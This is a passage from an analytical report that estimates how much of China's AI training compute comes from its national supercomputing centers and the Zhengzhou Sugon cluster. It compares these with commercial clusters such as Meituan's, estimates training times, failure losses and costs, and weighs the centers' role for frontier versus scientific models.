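| DeepSeek | V4 | Nvidia GPUs, according to media reports |
| Alibaba | Training of language models | Nvidia H800s on a network of its own design |
| Alibaba | Next Qwen model | Chips from its own unit T-Head, according to a headline |
| Meituan | LongCat-2.0 | About 50,000 Ascend cards |
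| iFlytek | Spark | Ascend clusters, starting with one of 10,000 cards |
| Baidu | Ernie 5.1 | Its own Kunlun chips |

The entries for V4, LongCat-2.0, Spark and Ernie come from Digital Frontline's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026). An and colleagues describe Alibaba's H800 network. Yicai published the headline about Qwen on its website in November 2026.

LongCat-2.0 is the most relevant comparison because its developer, the delivery company Meituan, trained it using only Chinese chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, 100 times the amount used for Tianyuan, in a little over a month. Meituan used AI accelerators rather than a Sunway or Tianhe machine.

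The state is making a similar choice. The Shaoguan cluster opened in July 2026 for work on trillion-parameter models, and Southern Daily describes it as strategic infrastructure for national foundation models. Its FP16 peak is 9 EFLOP/s, compared with 11 for LineShine. Guangdong already had two national supercomputing centers, so building a separate cluster suggests that its backers thought the centers' machines were unsuitable for this work or too busy.

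### What silence can show

For many models, no one outside the company knows which machine it used for training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large AI clusters, matches at least eight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and China Telecom to possible machines but marks every match as unconfirmed. The evidence above also doesn't settle where other leading developers, Moonshot and Zhipu, trained their models.

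When a technical report doesn't mention a national center, how much that matters depends on whether the developer would have mentioned one. In terms of odds,

odds after silence = odds before × P(silence if trained there) / P(silence if trained elsewhere)

A developer's silence about the centers is only weak evidence that it didn't use one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer used a center, that four out of five developers that used one would keep quiet about it, and that those that trained elsewhere would never mention the centers. If the developer says nothing about them, the probability that it used one falls only to about 8%. Four out of five is a guess, but developers do have reasons to keep quiet. Seven of the centers are on the US Entity List, and a company that wants foreign customers or suppliers gains nothing by advertising the connection.

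Silence from the centers themselves is more informative, because they tend to publicize their AI work. Tianjin announced Tianyuan as soon as it had a model to show, and Zhengzhou announced that it had merely installed DeepSeek-R1. A center that had trained a leading commercial model would probably want to announce it. If only one in five such centers would keep quiet, the same 10% probability falls to about 2%.

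A company's statement about what hardware it used to train a model is better evidence than no statement at all. If Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on an Ascend cluster, the main run didn't take place on New Sunway. But a company could have used a center for smaller jobs, such as preparing data or testing a design, without mentioning it in a report on the finished model.

### The case for the centers, and the objections

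The centers are most useful to people who can't build their own cluster. An AI research institute in Henan that works on cancer drugs told Henan Daily that one training run takes about 500 GPUs for 33 days, or 400,000 card-hours. The institute had relied on renting commercial GPUs from various suppliers. Its runs were often cut short when a supplier took the hardware back or gave it to another customer, and it couldn't pursue several projects at once. One researcher there said people with little computing power avoid ideas that need a lot of it.

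A public facility could help such a group by guaranteeing it a few hundred cards for a month. But the institute hopes for help from the new cluster at Zhengzhou's core node, not from the older university-run center. When the new cluster had 60,000 cards, China Daily described it as the country's largest dedicated to AI for science.

National centers can also keep local users' sensitive data, such as mineral surveys, on a publicly controlled machine. Their staff know how to run simulations, which produce training data for many scientific models. A model like Kunshu needs so little computing that the speed of the hardware hardly matters. A geological survey usually lacks people who can adapt a model, and the Zhengzhou center supplied them.

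The Tianjin center's own team led the work on Kunshu and was a partner in the air-quality agent, but the center has over 10,000 clients and can't assign a team to each. Clients without a team have to use software that already works. On the MT-3000, they depend on projects such as MTTorch keeping up with new versions of PyTorch and new kinds of models.

Commercial developers faced the same problem with Ascend cards and solved it with far more people. Huawei assigned several hundred staff to its work with iFlytek, and at the peak over 1,000 engineers were working on it at iFlytek's headquarters, according to Digital Frontline. Meituan began its own work on Chinese chips in 2023 and had to rewrite many basic operations, some to make the arithmetic more accurate. A university group can benefit from that work by renting Ascend cards, but on a Sunway or Tianhe machine it would have to do much more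 itself or wait for the center to do it.

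## How much of China's AI compute the centers supply

Few AI models are known to come from the national supercomputing centers, and the centers also hold only a small share of China's computing capacity. Measured by peak 16-bit speed, their machines make up about 1% of the official national total for AI computing, or between 2% and 3% if the Zhengzhou cluster is included. The cards on the National Supercomputing Internet make up between 2% and 5%, but most of the sites on that network belong to other owners.

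### The centers' own machines

New Sunway, Tianhe-3 and LineShine account for nearly all of the centers' 16-bit capacity. New Sunway peaks at 5.7 to 5.9 EFLOP/s in FP16, Tianhe-3 at about 5.1 to 6.4 and LineShine at about 11. *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms* (2026), a simulation study, gives LineShine's FP64 speed only as "over 2.5" EFLOP/s. LineShine is four times as fast in FP16, so 10 EFLOP/s is a safe lower figure. Together, the three machines have 21 to 23 EFLOP/s of FP16 capacity.

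The smaller machines add little. If Guangzhou's Tianhe Xingyi has half an EFLOP/s in FP64 and the same four-to-one ratio, it adds 2 EFLOP/s, and Zhengzhou's Songshan adds about 0.4. Together they raise the upper end of the range to 26 EFLOP/s.

The 16-bit speeds of the Kunshan and Chengdu machines are unclear, but ORISE offers a rough comparison. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* calls it a leading GPU-based supercomputer in China. It has 28,344 Hygon accelerators similar to AMD's MI60. Its peak is 200 PFLOP/s, probably in FP64, so it should reach about 0.8 EFLOP/s in FP16. A machine of that size in each city would together add less than 2 EFLOP/s.

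Newer AI hardware needs far fewer nodes to reach the same speed. The study also describes a cluster from the Chinese company Tecorigin that has 512 nodes with eight accelerators each. Its peak FP16 speed is 1.31 EFLOP/s, more than a fifth of what New Sunway gets from over 100,000 nodes.

### Adding the Zhengzhou cluster

Sugon 8000 needs a separate count because it doesn't belong to a national center. If each of its 100,000 cards reaches 480 TFLOP/s, the cluster's peak is

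100,000 × 480 TFLOP/s = 48 EFLOP/s

or about eight times New Sunway's FP16 peak. The 480 figure is the BF16 speed of the card that Zhai and colleagues used for BaGuaLu-2, and its match with the Zhengzhou card is an assumption.

Elephant News' *依托国家超算互联网核心节点 筑牢数智河南底座* (2026), a Henan broadcast report, compares the cluster's peak to all of humanity calculating for 200 years. Eight billion people each doing one calculation per second would do about 5 × 10^19 calculations in that time. A machine that did them all in one second would run at about 50 EFLOP/s, which is roughly consistent with the 48 EFLOP/s figure.

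The report's other figures fit less well. It lists 60 EFLOP/s of computing power for all of Henan, including over 20 at a single China Unicom site. If both figures are for 16-bit formats, that leaves no more than 40 EFLOP/s for Sugon 8000. The provincial total could be out of date, or the figures could mix number formats. A range of 40 to 48 EFLOP/s for the cluster allows for either possibility.

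With the cluster included, the total is 61 to 74 EFLOP/s. CNIS, the machine used in the atomic-force study, is probably part of Sugon 8000, so its 21 EFLOP/s should not be added separately.

### Everything on the National Supercomputing Internet

In September 2026 the platform reported over 250,000 cards, the same figure as in July, according to National Business Daily's *国家超算互联网用户突破170万* (2026). Chinese hardware made up more than 95% of its computing power.

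Most of the sites on the platform belong to other organizations. By May 2026 it had connected more than 30 supercomputing and AI computing centers in 14 provinces, according to a news item published with Guo's *首周全负载运行* (2026). TMTPost's *国家超算互联网入驻国家数据局算力网监测调度试验验证平台* (2026) describes the platform's role as building and running the scheduling system, developing services and writing technical standards. It has "gathered" the cards rather than bought them. A city government that lists its AI cluster there still owns the cluster and can rent it to other customers, so counting those cards as the national centers' capacity would overstate what the centers have.

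The cards' combined speed is very uncertain because the models of about 150,000 of them are unknown. If these unknown cards are all as slow as those in ORISE, at about 30 TFLOP/s each, they add less than 5 EFLOP/s to Sugon 8000. If they all reach 480 TFLOP/s, the platform's total is 120 EFLOP/s. The plausible range is therefore 45 to 120 EFLOP/s. The platform's 3.5 million CPU cores would add less than 3 EFLOP/s even if each were as fast as a core in LineShine.

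### The official national total

China had 2,592 EFLOP/s of "intelligent computing" at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year earlier (Zhou and Zhao, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, 2026). The figure comes from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which repeated it on November 24 (Yicai, *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%*, 2026).

Neither report gives the number format, but it is almost certainly FP16. *我国算力“一张网、一盘棋、一体化”发展格局基本形成* (Cui, 2026) labels the previous figure in the series, 2,185 EFLOP/s at the end of June, as FP16.

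None of the three reports explains whether the total includes machines that are installed but not yet switched on, or gives the minimum size for a site to count. Chinese statistics have usually treated supercomputing as a separate category, so the total may leave out LineShine and similar machines, though adding them would raise it by only 1%.

A bigger uncertainty is which peak speeds the ministry adds up. Chipmakers often advertise a peak speed that is twice the normal one and applies only when half the numbers in a matrix are zero. If officials used those figures throughout, the true total would be about 1,300 EFLOP/s, and the shares in the table would double.

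| Count | Peak 16-bit speed (EFLOP/s) | Share of official total |
|---|---|---|
| National centers' own machines | 21 to 26 | 0.8% to 1.0% |
| The same machines plus Sugon 8000 | 61 to 74 | 2.4% to 2.9% |
| All cards on the National Supercomputing Internet | 45 to 120 | 1.7% to 4.6% |

Even the centers' machines and everything on the platform combined would have at most 146 EFLOP/s, less than 6% of the official total.

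The centers' share is probably falling. Between June and September 2026, the official total grew by 407 EFLOP/s. At that rate, the country adds as much AI capacity every five or six days as all the national centers' machines have, and the equivalent of another Sugon 8000 about every 11 days. The government's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOP/s, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). If the country meets that target and the centers add nothing, their share would be about 0.25%.

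### How the 2025 dataset counted

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* is the most detailed independent attempt at this kind of count. Its researchers, several of them from the research group Epoch AI, used company announcements, TOP500 entries and other public sources to collect data on about 500 systems that operated between 2019 and early 2025. For each system, they multiplied the number of chips by the advertised peak speed per chip, excluding the doubled speeds advertised for matrices with many zeros.

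A system had to be on one campus, use chips suited to AI and, when it opened, be at least 1% as fast as the world's leading system. New Sunway and Tianhe-3 would have trouble meeting the chip requirement, which includes fast memory, because both use ordinary DDR4.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so it can't provide a national total for China. China had about 15% of the capacity it covers in early 2025, and the United States had 75%. The dataset is more useful for tracking ownership over time. Companies owned about 40% of the covered capacity in 2019 and 80% in 2025. The leading company systems became 2.7 times as fast each year, compared with 1.9 times for the leading public ones. The small share held by China's national centers fits this worldwide shift from public research machines to company clusters.

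### Comparison with commercial providers

More than 90% of the official total lies outside the centers and the platform, but that share is hard to divide among Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, the telecom operators and everyone else. Companies often report spending or numbers of cards rather than FLOP/s, and an operator and its customer may both count the same machines. Individual clusters are easier to compare.

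| Owner or user | Hardware | Peak 16-bit speed (EFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Meituan, for LongCat-2.0 | About 50,000 Ascend cards | 20 to 45 (estimate) |
| China Unicom, one site in Henan | Unknown | Over 20 (format unknown) |
| Shaoguan AI cluster | Over 10,000 Ascend cards | 9 |
| DeepSeek, older cluster | 10,000 Nvidia A100s | 3 |
| LineShine | 45,360 LX2 processors | 10 to 11 |

The range for Meituan depends on the card. The low end uses the outside estimate for the Ascend 910B, and the high end uses the speed per card at Shaoguan.

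Meituan trained one model on hardware with roughly one to two times the combined 16-bit capacity of the national centers' machines. China Unicom's Henan site has nearly as much capacity as the centers combined, and Elephant News reports that the site will exceed 80 EFLOP/s when complete. China Mobile, another state-controlled operator, is building gigawatt-scale data center parks, according to China Daily. One gigawatt would power about eight clusters like Sugon 8000.

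A developer that can't get enough capacity from Alibaba would probably try one of these state-controlled operators before a supercomputing center.

### How long a training run would take

National shares don't show whether a particular model would fit on a particular machine. A simple formula gives the training time:

T = C / (n × p × u)

T is the time in seconds, C the number of FLOPs the model requires, n the number of processors, p the peak speed of each and u the MFU. BaGuaLu-2 sustained 2.012 EFLOP/s on 12,288 cards, so a job of 10^25 FLOPs would take

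10^25 / (2.012 × 10^18) ≈ 5.0 × 10^6 seconds

or about 58 days. This job is about 1.6 times as large as the earlier 70-billion-parameter example. The table repeats the calculation for a job ten times as large, for other machines and for lower MFUs.

| Hardware | MFU | Sustained speed (EFLOP/s) | Days for 10^25 FLOPs | Days for 10^26 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 cards (BaGuaLu-2) | 34% | 2.01 | 58 | 575 |
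| 12,288 cards | 20% | 1.18 | 98 | 981 |
| 100,000 cards | 35% | 16.8 | 7 | 69 |
| 100,000 cards | 20% | 9.6 | 12 | 121 |
| 100,000 cards | 10% | 4.8 | 24 | 241 |
| All of LineShine | 20% | 2.2 | 53 | 526 |
| All of New Sunway | 19% | 1.1 | 103 | 1,032 |

Only the speed in the first row comes from a test of language-model training on the hardware listed. Zhai and colleagues round the MFU in that row up to 35%. New Sunway's 19% comes from BaGuaLu. LineShine's 20% is a guess based on its FP32 results in the atomic-force study. The rows for 100,000 cards assume that a single model can use the whole cluster, which Sugon's senior vice president said was not yet possible.

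LineShine, New Sunway or an eighth of Sugon 8000 could each complete the smaller job in two to four months. The larger job would take any of them a year and a half, which is too long because the model would be out of date before training finished. It would instead require most of Sugon 8000 for at least two months.

### Why capacity is not supply

The official total measures the capacity that owners have installed. At the conference where the ministry announced the June figure, He Baohong, chief engineer of a government research academy, said policymakers were now paying more attention to whether anybody can find, schedule and use that capacity, Cui reported.

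A rough formula for the computing that actually reaches large training runs is

supply = peak × share of time allocated × share of time working × MFU

Suppose large training runs get a quarter of Sugon 8000's time, the system is operational for 95% of that time, and the runs reach an MFU of 35%. It would then supply 48 EFLOP/s × 0.25 × 0.95 × 0.35, or about 4 EFLOP/s. Over a year, this comes to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOPs, enough for about a dozen training runs of 10^25 FLOPs each or one of 10^26 FLOPs.

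If the national centers' machines spend a tenth of their time on large training runs at a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 20%, they supply about 0.4 EFLOP/s. That is enough for one 10^25 FLOP training run per year across all the centers. Commercial clusters also lose capacity to failures and low MFU, so the centers probably differ from them most in how much time they allocate to large training runs. The figures of a quarter and a tenth are guesses.

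AI training competes with scientific work for time on the centers' machines. The Zhengzhou cluster has simulated 3.16 trillion atoms on 90,000 cards and turbulence on 88,000, according to Zhao Guangli's *“大国重器”从专业工具走向“人人可用”* (2026). Neither simulation could have run alongside a training job the size of BaGuaLu-2's. The cluster was full in its first week and handled more than 500,000 jobs on its busiest day, according to Guo. A two-month training run on a full machine has to displace other users.

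The platform gives out most of its free computing time in small amounts. New users get 200 card-hours and can get 20 more for describing their research and 20 for each friend they invite, up to 1,000, according to Zhao Guangli's *国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线！* (2026). Teams that publish examples of their work can get larger grants, which had a maximum of 1,000 card-hours in June. The July announcement offers "a thousand cards" with no duration, which may be the same amount with a word missing. The 58-day job on 12,288 cards takes 17 million card-hours, as much as 17,000 grants of 1,000 card-hours.

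**Failures.** A Sugon engineer told Guo that a cluster of 100,000 cards has about 3 billion components and that a small fluctuation in any of them can affect the whole system. If each card and its share of the equipment around it fails once in five years, a 12,288-card job has a failure every three and a half hours and a 100,000-card job has one every 26 minutes. Restarting 512 cards took 284 seconds in Zhai and colleagues' test. If the software saves its progress every five minutes, each failure also destroys an average of two and a half minutes of work. At these rates, the smaller job loses about 3% of its time and the larger one 27%, which would extend the 69-day run in the table to about 95 days. Restarting 100,000 cards would probably take longer than 284 seconds, but spare nodes and better software could reduce the loss.

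TMTPost reports that the platform has adapted more than 1,800 open models to its hardware. This mostly helps people who want to run or fine-tune an existing model, not developers who need training kernels for Sunway or Tianhe processors.

**Price.** The platform values its package for new users at about 1,000 yuan. The package includes tokens and storage as well as the 200 card-hours, so this puts a card-hour at no more than about 5 yuan. At that price, the 58-day job would cost at most 85 million yuan ($13 million). An analyst told Guo that a 100,000-card project brings Chinese suppliers orders on the scale of 10 billion yuan. Over five years of continuous use, that comes to about 2.3 yuan per card-hour before electricity and staff, so 5 yuan could plausibly cover the costs. A university group would need a subsidy to pay for the job, but a large developer could afford it and would probably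 find it harder to reserve 12,288 cards for two months.

### Are the centers a meaningful channel for frontier training?

The centers could play an important role despite their small share of national capacity. The official total combines many separate sites, most of them useless for a single large training run. If Sugon 8000 has 48 EFLOP/s connected by one network, it could be among the country's largest clusters, even with less than 2% of national capacity. The state could also bypass the usual allocation rules and reserve it for a favored developer. The new US rule on remote access could push more developers toward it.

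This argument is much stronger for the Zhengzhou cluster than for the national centers. According to Sugon, AI companies have already completed pretraining runs there on 10,000 cards. New Sunway, Tianhe-3 and LineShine could each train a fairly large model, but doing so would take up most of the machine for months and require software that few developers know.

A frontier developer also needs computing for far more than the final training run. It first tests designs, data and training methods on smaller models, and later uses more computing to refine the finished model and serve it to customers. A company with its own cluster can move chips among these tasks from day to day, while one that rents a supercomputer for two months has to do most of this work elsewhere, on different chips, and then port its code to the rented machine.

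Pooling the 250,000 cards on the National Supercomputing Internet would change how much the centers could contribute to AI training, if it worked. Cui reported that Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told the conference that delays between sites around Beijing are low enough to divide one task among several of them. That is true for some tasks, but exchanging gradients between sites at every training step also takes high bandwidth, which low delay doesn't provide.

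The national centers are therefore not a significant source of compute for frontier training. Sugon 8000 could be one for a few developers at a time, at a scale of around 10,000 cards, if its managers are willing to turn other users away.

### Smaller and scientific models

The centers have a much better case here because most scientific models need only a small part of a large machine. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* lists the hardware behind earlier models of atomic forces:

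| Model | Year | Parameters | Hardware | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHGNet | 2023 | 0.4 million | 1 Nvidia A100 | 8.3 days |
| eqV2 | 2024 | 86 million | 64 Nvidia A100s | 6 days |
| UMA | 2025 | 1.4 billion | 256 Nvidia H200s | 21 days |

The largest of these models, UMA, was trained on only 256 GPUs. A CNIS card is about as fast as an H200 in FP32 arithmetic. If the Zhengzhou cards are the same, the cluster could train about 390 models of that size at once. The national centers' own machines have less capacity, but they could realistically allocate the equivalent of a few hundred GPUs to a job, and a queue can handle jobs of that size.

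Many of these models also depend on FP64 simulations and FP32 training, which may run slowly on an AI cluster built mainly for 16-bit and 8-bit formats. The centers must supply well over 1% of the computing power suited to this work, though there is no national FP64 total from which to estimate their share.

There is also some evidence of industrial use. Zhao Guangli reports that a Sugon vice president said the platform has supplied AI training to half of the country's leading carmakers. Without a definition of "leading" or a figure for card-hours, this could mean anything from a trial to a large contract. If the claim is accurate, companies that can afford commercial clouds still find the platform worth using for some of their training.

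The main objection is that small jobs are also the easiest to run elsewhere. Almost any cloud company can rent out 64 cards, usually with software the customer already knows, so a center has to compete on subsidized prices, guaranteed time, FP64 or help from its staff. These advantages may not justify porting code for a company that only wants to adapt a language model. But a center may be the only place where a university group that needs simulations as well as training can afford to do both.
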